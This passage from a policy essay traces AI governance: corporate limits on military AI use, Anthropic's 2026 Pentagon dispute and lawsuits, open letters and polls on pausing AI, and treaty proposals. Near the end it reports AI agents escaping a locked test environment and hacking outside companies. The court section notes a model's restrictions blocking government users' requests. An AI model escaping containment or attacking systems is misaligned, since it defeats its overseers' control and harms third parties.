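Perry World House sees more room for agreement on the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems than on other AI or nuclear issues. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so rules agreed now would apply while their systems were still changing. It would be most useful to extend the Lima sentence to the warning and advice that leaders receive before they decide, which the Western powers' 2022 promise already covers on paper. China and the United States could begin by telling each other how they test AI systems used for this purpose and train the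 people who rely on them, without revealing how the systems work.

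## Company limits on military use: a norm that was partly reversed

Armies buy much of their AI from companies, and a company can refuse to sell it for certain purposes. In 2018, thousands of Google employees pressed the company to leave a Pentagon drone project. Google left and promised not to build weapons, but it dropped the promise in February 2025. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the US armed forces use its models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and military contractors.

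### The campaign inside Google

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone footage with AI, because its staff could not watch all of it. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. Many Google employees learned of the work only in early 2018 and began to organise on internal mailing lists.

In April employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that Google "should not be in the business of war". Software Ethics Casebook reproduces their demands that Google cancel Maven, and that it publish and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. By May nearly 4,000 employees, just under 5% of the workforce, had signed the letter, and about a dozen had resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision.

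More than 90 academics added outside pressure by publishing a letter asking Google to end its work on Maven and support a treaty against autonomous weapons, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*. Over a thousand researchers eventually signed, including people Google might have wanted to hire.

On 1 June, executives told staff that Google would not renew the 18-month contract when it ended in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reported that they did not promise to refuse other military AI work. Six days later Pichai published Google's *AI Principles*, which ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. Google would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, according to AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018).

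The employees had therefore won less than they asked for. The principal purpose of software that labels vehicles in drone footage is arguably to sort images, even if an officer later uses the labels to choose a target. On that reading, the new principles would have allowed Maven itself.

Google also gave up little by leaving Maven. According to leaked emails, the contract was initially worth about $15 million, or roughly 0.01% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, though managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. The campaign changed what Google did, but it did not stop the military from using AI on drone footage, because the Pentagon found other suppliers. Palantir, a data analysis company, became Maven's leading contractor and won a $480 million contract for it in 2024.

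### How far the limit spread

Google's principles influenced its decision in October 2018 to withdraw from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit the principles. It also lacked some of the security certifications the contract required.

Its largest rivals did not adopt a similar limit. Microsoft said the same month that it would keep supplying the armed forces. When some employees asked it in 2019 to cancel a $479 million contract for army headsets, chief executive Satya Nadella replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from democratically elected institutions. Amazon's Jeff Bezos also defended military work. Without the two biggest cloud providers, the limit never came close to a norm cascade.

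Several AI developers did write limits into their terms of use, then relaxed them.

| Company | Earlier limit | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | no weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms | removed both pledges in February 2025 |
| OpenAI | no "military and warfare" uses | removed this ban in January 2024 but kept one on developing or using weapons |
| Meta | no military use of its openly released Llama models | made an exception for US agencies and their contractors in November 2024 |
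| Anthropic | broad restrictions on weapons and surveillance | loosened them for national security customers but kept two limits |

Most of these companies had little defence business when they adopted their limits. The limits show that a ban on military use was respectable at the time, but they are little evidence of whether a company would keep one when a large contract depended on it.

### Why the companies returned to defence work

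OpenAI said in 2024 that it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, suited its mission. Critics replied that the old wording had been clearer. It is easy to tell whether a customer is an army, but much harder to tell whether a model that summarises intelligence for a strike is being used as a weapon. By the end of that year OpenAI was working with the arms maker Anduril on defences against drones.

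James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, two senior Google executives, explained the change by writing that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. The new principles refer to international law and human rights, and allow projects whose likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Human Rights Watch responded that the reversal showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. The change also weakened employees' position inside the company. Under the old list, an engineer could object that Google had promised not to do a project, but now the managers who want a contract can also decide that its benefits outweigh its risks.

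Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 had meanwhile made defence work more respectable in Silicon Valley, and competition with China gave companies a patriotic reason to take it. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Their combined maximum is more than fifty times Maven's initial value to Google. The sums are still small for companies of this size, which probably valued access to a powerful customer more than the money.

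### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what went wrong. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical way to enforce them.

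In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

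Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about who should set the limits. A lawful-use clause would permit more if Congress relaxed the law or government lawyers read it more loosely, while Anthropic's two limits would not change.

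On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

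### Punishment and its effects

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In early March the Pentagon formally applied the supply chain label. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls this unprecedented.

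Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began cutting ties. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company estimated that the full measures would eliminate 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic made this estimate while seeking a court's protection, and the government pointed out in court that the company's valuation had since risen. By then, however, a judge had suspended most of the measures.

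The Pentagon had not given up on a deal. On 2 March its chief negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote the memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Two days later he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

### What rivals and their employees did

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said the deal included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff. OpenAI's decision to advertise safeguards is still evidence that a narrower norm had survived, because the company would not have needed to mention autonomous weapons or surveillance if it thought nobody cared about them.

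Google later agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks. About 1,000 employees signed an open letter against the deal, up from roughly 600 a week earlier, according to PixelMind AI's *1,000 Google Workers Sign Letter Against Pentagon AI Deal*, which summarises a Fortune report. That is about 0.5% of the workforce, a tenth of the share that signed the 2018 petition, though the comparison is imperfect because an open letter exposes signatories more than an internal petition does. Google did not back down, and Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, judged that employees had limited leverage.

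Some OpenAI and Google employees, instead of lobbying their own managers, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. The docket published by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse also lists retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and TechNet, the trade group that had opposed compulsory audits in Illinois. Many of these supporters had no stake in Claude's terms of use. Contractors who had never adopted Anthropic's limits still had a reason to defend it, because they feared that the government could do the same to them.

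### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, DC, because the Pentagon had relied on two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair hearing before imposing the measures. She held that the statute in that case, a 2010 law concerning an "adversary" who might sabotage a military system, did not apply to a company that had openly stated its terms. The Pentagon had known about the two limits when it gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Lin also held that Hegseth had no authority to order the wider boycott.

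The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one, under a broader law from 2018. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and that the majority held that good intentions are no defence. Anthropic had no hidden switch in Claude, but it shaped each new version through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the one such case that Lin examined, a health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem.

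The courts also disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought it wanted to make an example of a critic, while the appeals court thought it had excluded a supplier that refused an essential contract term. The appeals court's view is more dangerous for company limits, because it makes refusal alone enough to justify the label. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and being labeled a national security threat.

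On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

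In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The effect may go further than the law requires, because lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether. Other officials have been friendlier. In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model the company was offering for cyber defence, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

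### What a company's limit depends on

Google's employees had leverage in 2018 because the company needed AI researchers and other employers wanted them too. Most staff have less leverage now. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it fired about 50 people after protests against a cloud contract with Israel. The best AI researchers are, if anything, harder to replace than before, so a letter from fifty of them might worry a company more than one from a thousand employees in other departments. But these researchers may also have priorities other than military use. In July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed a joint letter asking the US government to help pace AI development.

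A limit also has more force if the customer cannot buy elsewhere. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the six-month phase-out suggests that the Pentagon could not replace it immediately. But Hegseth also told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI's deal, hours after Anthropic's exclusion, showed that at least one vendor was ready to take Anthropic's place.

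The government's reaction changed the most between 2018 and 2026. After losing Google as a contractor in 2018, the Pentagon hired another, and the government did not penalize Google. In 2026 the government made restraint less attractive, which is the opposite of how disapproval worked in the game between two developers, where it discouraged racing.

In the same invented payoffs, let racing stand for accepting the Pentagon's terms, which still loses a company 1.5 through disapproval, and suppose the government takes 1 from any company that refuses alone. If the rival also refuses with probability p, refusing is worth 4p − (1 − p), or 5p − 1, and accepting is worth 3p + 0.5. Refusing is then the better choice only if a company is more than 75% confident that its rival will refuse, up from 50% without the penalty. If the government could also punish both companies for refusing together, any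 penalty above 0.5 would make refusing the worse choice, however confident each company was that the other would refuse.

Companies would be much safer refusing together than alone, because a government would find it hard to exclude every good supplier at once. They could attempt this by each committing to keep the two limits if the others did. Competition law might prevent such an agreement, because authorities are suspicious of rivals who agree on the terms they will offer a customer. In any case, Anthropic's main rivals were competing for the same work.

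Anthropic has nevertheless kept its two limits through nine months of pressure. Its commercial business is large enough to survive without the Pentagon, and the California court protected it from the broadest measures. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts would probably have signed.

### Who should decide

Many people who dislike the government's methods still think it was right about who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. A commander who depends on an AI system also needs to know that it will be available. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any wider role in operations, but a military should not have to call a supplier during a missile attack, even occasionally.

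In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) presents the view of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Company discretion can also work against causes that Anthropic's supporters favour, and anyone who wants companies to be free to refuse has to accept those refusals too. In 2022, for example, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

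This is a good argument against letting suppliers set the rules of war, but a weaker one for punishing a supplier that declines to sell. Anthropic offered to leave, and both the company and Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another vendor. Such a refusal makes one product unavailable for certain uses but leaves the government's authority intact. The company may also know things the customer doesn't, such as how often its model makes identification errors.

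"Elected government" includes Congress as well as the defence secretary. Congress could decide how far the military may use AI to watch Americans or select targets, and its rules would bind the Pentagon and every supplier. Companies would then not have to choose between a contract and their principles. The department's existing policy on autonomous weapons is only an internal directive, which a defence secretary can rewrite without a vote. A lawful-use clause restricts the military only as far as the law does, and much of the law on the two uses Anthropic refused does not exist yet.

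## Open letters and public opinion: calls to pause or prohibit advanced AI

A company that limits its own conduct can lose work to a rival within hours, as Anthropic did. Since 2023, campaigners have therefore asked for limits on all developers at once, often through open letters. By early December 2026, no government had paused or prohibited advanced AI. But most Americans now tell pollsters that AI is developing too fast, and presidents and prime ministers repeat warnings that few would have made before 2023.

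### Four texts and what came of them

| Text | Demand | Signatures | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 31,810 | no major developer paused |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | several hundred experts and public figures | leaders repeated the warning |
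| Red lines call, September 2025 | an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026 | more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | no agreement |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | 134,015 | no prohibition |

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included "all key actors". If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose one. OpenAI had written that it might "at some point" be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the signers replied, "That point is now." They cited the OECD AI Principles as legal precedent for their demand that systems be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", although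 the principles are voluntary and set a much lower standard.

More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter by the time Fortune (2023) reported its launch. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, earlier in the month he signed. In April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, but in May Google announced that it was training its next large model, Gemini.

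The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the pause letter, but two months later all three signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Eight days after its release, Rishi Sunak announced the summit later held at Bletchley Park. In September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen quoted the sentence in her annual speech to the European Parliament. Sunak might have held a summit anyway, given the excitement about ChatGPT, but von der Leyen's speech shows that the statement provided wording leaders could use.

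The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by Niki Iliadis, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Mark Nitzberg, was more specific about timing than content. A red line is a prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that governments agree is too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. The organisers offered examples but endorsed none, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. They also made existing agreements sound stronger than they are. They wrote that the United States and China had agreed not to delegate nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI, but the sentence the two countries agreed to in Lima covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Another example, a ban on mass surveillance, rests on UNESCO's recommendation, which is voluntary.

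Senior UN officials have since taken up the idea. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for internationally agreed red lines (Stanciuc 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). In November, António Guterres proposed a deadline for a framework on AI risks, Xinhua reported, but it falls almost a year later than the campaign wanted.

The superintelligence statement appeared on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). The signers included Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Future of Life Institute announced more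 than 15,000 signatures on the first day.

### What a list of names can change

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement partly because people found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI. It wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared those fears. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An anonymous survey that few people read can measure a hidden opinion without making anyone more willing to express it.

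Suppose 60 of the 100 researchers at a company think AI could cause a catastrophe, but each of them guesses that only ten colleagues agree. None will speak up without the support of at least 30. All 60 stay silent, which seems to confirm their guess. An organiser then collects signatures in confidence and promises to publish the names only if at least 30 people sign. Signing is now safe, because nobody will be named alongside only a few others. If 40 sign, the other 20 worried researchers learn that they have more than the 30 supporters they need to speak up.

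A list of signatories is less useful for measuring how common an opinion is, because it does not count the people who saw the letter and declined to sign. In a late 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The signers were therefore not a tiny fringe, though a researcher can think the risk is 10% and still oppose a pause.

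Some early signatures on the pause letter were false. They included that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter and had not signed it. The red lines organisers check every submission before publishing it.

Who signs an open letter can matter more than how many people do. The heads of three leading AI companies gave the warning about extinction a credibility that campaigners lacked, as retired generals had done for a landmine ban. Steve Bannon's and Susan Rice's signatures showed Republicans and Democrats that a ban on superintelligence was not just the other party's cause.

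### Why short texts attract more signers

The 22-word extinction statement does not specify who should reduce the risk, how, or what they should give up to do it, so Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei could sign it and keep training larger models. The pause letter gave readers many more reasons not to sign. Someone who wanted a pause might still have disliked its passages on watermarks, legal liability or "digital minds".

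Members of the public could sign both of the Future of Life Institute's texts, and the shorter one, from late 2025, has more than four times as many signatures as the earlier pause letter. Its brevity is part of the explanation, but far more people were also using AI by then, and it had more famous supporters. Its demand was more drastic, but it would prohibit something that did not yet exist, while the pause letter asked laboratories to stop work immediately.

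A short text can also hide disagreement among its signatories. Computer scientist Stuart Russell said the superintelligence statement was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. The wording supports both readings, because the prohibition would end once there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". Developers might achieve consensus within a few years if it means agreement among 60% of researchers, but a small group of sceptics could keep the ban in place indefinitely if it means 95%.

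### What Americans tell pollsters

American polls have found majorities for slowing AI since the first letter, but the size of the majority depends heavily on the question. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov told 20,810 adults that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks", then asked about a six-month pause, which 69% supported. Rethink Priorities, a research group, used more balanced wording with 2,444 adults the same month and found 51% in favour. Sampling error accounts for only about two points of the 18-point gap, so most of it probably comes from the wording and how each organisation recruited its respondents.

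In later polls, Quinnipiac University asked about human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), while the AP-NORC Center, which conducts surveys with the Associated Press, asked about the speed of AI development. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents the AP-NORC results.

| Poll | Respondents | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | six-month pause on some AI development | 69% support, 13% oppose |
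| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities, June 2023 | 2,407 US adults | the extinction statement | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | no superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | 64% agree |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Americans | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
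| AP-NORC, published October 2026 | US adults | speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

These figures do not form a trend, and the two results of 64% match by coincidence, since a person can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a ban on superintelligence. The Pew Research Center has asked the same question for years, so its results are a better guide to change. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. Both 2023 letters appeared during the rise, but so did GPT-4, and tens of millions of people were trying ChatGPT.

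Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls show. When the Future of Life Institute released its 2025 survey, its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently based that figure on the 5% who supported the current state of unregulated development. The other 95% must include undecided people and people who would accept fast development under some rules. Asked directly about superintelligence, 64% of respondents favored waiting, which is still a large majority.

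CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported in September 2026 that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances from AI.

### Agreement is cheaper than a vote

People can agree with a warning without thinking about it much. In the same Rethink Priorities survey that found 51% support for a pause, 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. A legislator who ignored the pause letter in 2023 was therefore unlikely to lose many votes over it.

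Concern about AI had become more personal by 2026. Among U.S. workers, 27% worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and 48% opposed it strongly (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). Opposition this strong can decide an election, and data centres became a prominent issue in major midterm races.

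About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half rated technological innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competition with China. This is awkward for politicians who justify rapid AI development by the race with Beijing. But respondents could call everything important, and about as many rated protecting workers that highly as rated human control. A question that made them choose between AI safety and cheaper health care would reveal more about their priorities. *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026) lists familiar economic issues as the leading national concerns.

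Voters who care about AI also have no obvious party to support. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. This keeps the issue nonpartisan, which campaigners want, but it also weakens the electoral threat behind their demands.

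Campaigners can gain allies by linking extinction risk to jobs and data centres, but these allies may not support an international limit on training. A town that blocks a data centre gets what it wanted even if the developer builds it in the next state and trains the same model there. A union might accept faster AI development in return for a guarantee against lay-offs.

### Halt now, or build the off switch first

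Campaigners who agree that nobody should build superintelligence soon disagree about what to ask for first. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to stop its development now. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for their 2025 book, would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to be reported in advance to a new international agency, which could monitor or pause them.

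The draft would also give governments 120 days from its entry into force to move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, to sites that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full theoretical speed they perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need two years to reach the banned level. Better algorithms would make small clusters more dangerous over time, and the agency's head could tighten the limits immediately, but a council would have to approve the change for it to last more than 30 days.

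That council would be hard for the great powers to accept. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats on it but no veto. Each would have one of 15 votes, and a majority could order an inspection. The United States and China would also have to give up their largest training runs.

The drafters advise against starting with smaller steps that only preserve the option of a halt, because they think the situation is already out of control and may not become much clearer before it is too late.

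In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, their MIRI colleagues Barnett and Scher (2025) start from the smaller steps. They propose that governments first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. Governments would track AI chips, learn to verify how owners use them, and agree in advance how to handle violations. They could later use the Off Switch for a "Halt", a global moratorium on frontier AI that might last decades.

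Barnett and Scher argue that an Off Switch needs less agreement than a Halt. A minister who doubts that AI could cause extinction may still want governments to be able to stop a project that helps terrorists make weapons. The switch could also take years to build, and if a disaster convinced leaders to stop AI development before it was ready, they would have no way to check that others had stopped too. MIRI's *Summary* of the proposal, updated in 2026, recommends starting with the Off Switch if a Halt is not yet politically feasible.

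Starting with monitoring also has a political risk. A government could register its chips, announce that it had dealt with the danger and go no further. Meanwhile, developers might make technical advances that no later agreement could reverse. Chip tracking is also harder to explain than "do not build superintelligence", so a demand for it may spread more slowly.

In the two-developer game, a public demand for a halt mainly raises the disapproval a racing developer faces, while monitoring raises each side's confidence that the other has stopped. A regime would probably need both. The MIRI treaty's rules on chips already contain much of an Off Switch, and its drafters expect separate treaties to cover different parts of their text, so governments could adopt the chip rules years before agreeing on a training ban. Chip tracking is the better first request to make of a government that is unwilling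 to halt today, because it would remain useful even if the fear of extinction proved exaggerated.

Another option is to make a halt depend on test results. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a computing threshold would submit to audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

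This depends on tests that do not yet exist. Britain's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over the burden of proof. One researcher wants tests that could persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, while others would make developers prove that it is safe. With weak tests, the first approach would let almost every model through and the second would stop almost all.

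The Future of Life Institute now emphasizes national laws more. In September 2026 Aguirre urged every country to hold executives criminally liable if their systems cause significant harm, and to halt recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. A country could pass such laws without waiting for a treaty, but most countries have no frontier developer to halt.

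### Whether draft treaties influence negotiations

Some supporters of an AI treaty doubt that detailed drafts help, because diplomats seldom adopt a text that outsiders wrote before talks began. In 1946 the American Baruch Plan and a Soviet counterproposal both failed, although both governments claimed to want nuclear weapons abolished. The two governments later limited testing, proliferation and missile numbers through separate treaties, working out the details as they negotiated. In 1997 a group of lawyers, scientists and activists wrote a long model convention on abolishing nuclear weapons, which Costa Rica circulated at the UN. The treaty that 122 states approved in 2017 was much shorter and postponed choosing a body to verify disarmament.

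On this view, governments need a shared aim more than a finished text. Members of the World Health Organization began work on a pandemic agreement in 2021 without agreeing on what had gone wrong during COVID-19. The agreement they adopted in 2025 gives the organisation no power to direct national policy.

Drafts have sometimes mattered, however. Austria's landmine text and the OECD's definition of AI both did, although they came from a government and an intergovernmental body. Negotiators are more likely to borrow a useful clause from a draft AI agreement, such as a definition of a chip cluster, than to adopt the whole text.

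Drafts also address the complaint that nobody knows what an AI treaty would contain, and they show governments what they would have to give up. But the compute threshold at which regulation would start still varies 10,000-fold, from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, across the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review.

### Hype, distraction and backlash

The first work cited in the pause letter was a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Within days of the letter's publication, the four publicly rejected it. They said it spread fear and hype about imaginary powerful minds and ignored the harm companies were already doing by exploiting workers, taking data and flooding the internet with synthetic text.

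Events have somewhat supported the letter's claims about capability. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the September 2026 Call for control of frontier AI cited recent escapes and break-ins by AI systems. These incidents make loss of control harder to dismiss as science fiction, though they do not show that extinction is likely.

The charge of commercial hype has more support. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the extinction statement, which implied that their products were immensely powerful but did not require their companies to do anything. None of them signed the superintelligence statement, which called for a ban that would have restricted their companies. They may have believed the warning and thought a ban unworkable, so their choices do not prove that they wanted publicity.

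In three experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms. Some of the 10,800 participants, drawn from the United States and Britain, read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not reduce their concern about bias or misinformation, and participants remained more worried about the immediate harms. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, Americans were similarly much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

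Readers can worry about both extinction and the present harms of AI more easily than a summit can cover both. Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations complained that Sunak had left workers and affected communities out of a meeting focused on distant dangers. That complaint was largely fair. But the attention to extinction did not stop EU negotiators from dealing with present harms. A month after the summit, they agreed on an AI Act that banned social scoring and some workplace emotion recognition, and also regulated the most powerful models.

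A backlash followed among investors and politicians. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that described slowing AI as a form of murder, because people would die whom AI could have saved. At the UN in September 2026, Trump rejected international control of AI and promised to "encourage it, not rein it in", according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

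The letters probably gave these opponents a convenient target, but investors and Trump would likely have resisted strict limits even without the letters. Investors already had money at stake, and Trump's main argument against slowing down is that China would gain an advantage. The wider public has shown little sign of a backlash. Three and a half years after the pause letter, Americans who thought AI was developing too fast outnumbered those who thought it was developing too slowly by eight to one.

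## The 2026 calls to slow development: employees, executives and the White House Accord

Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed neither the 2023 pause letter nor the 2025 superintelligence statement. In September 2026, all three said AI development should slow down. Within three weeks, their companies had signed an agreement at the White House that calls for audits but does not limit the speed of development. The episode tests how far a norm of restraint can spread, without legal backing, among the companies it would restrain.

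### From a staff letter to the White House

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated "pause" mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code, and it warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face.

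A week later, on 28 July, AI company employees published *Pacing the Frontier*, a one-sentence letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development (Notebookcheck, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signers want these tools in case a slowdown becomes necessary. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 on 2 August, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

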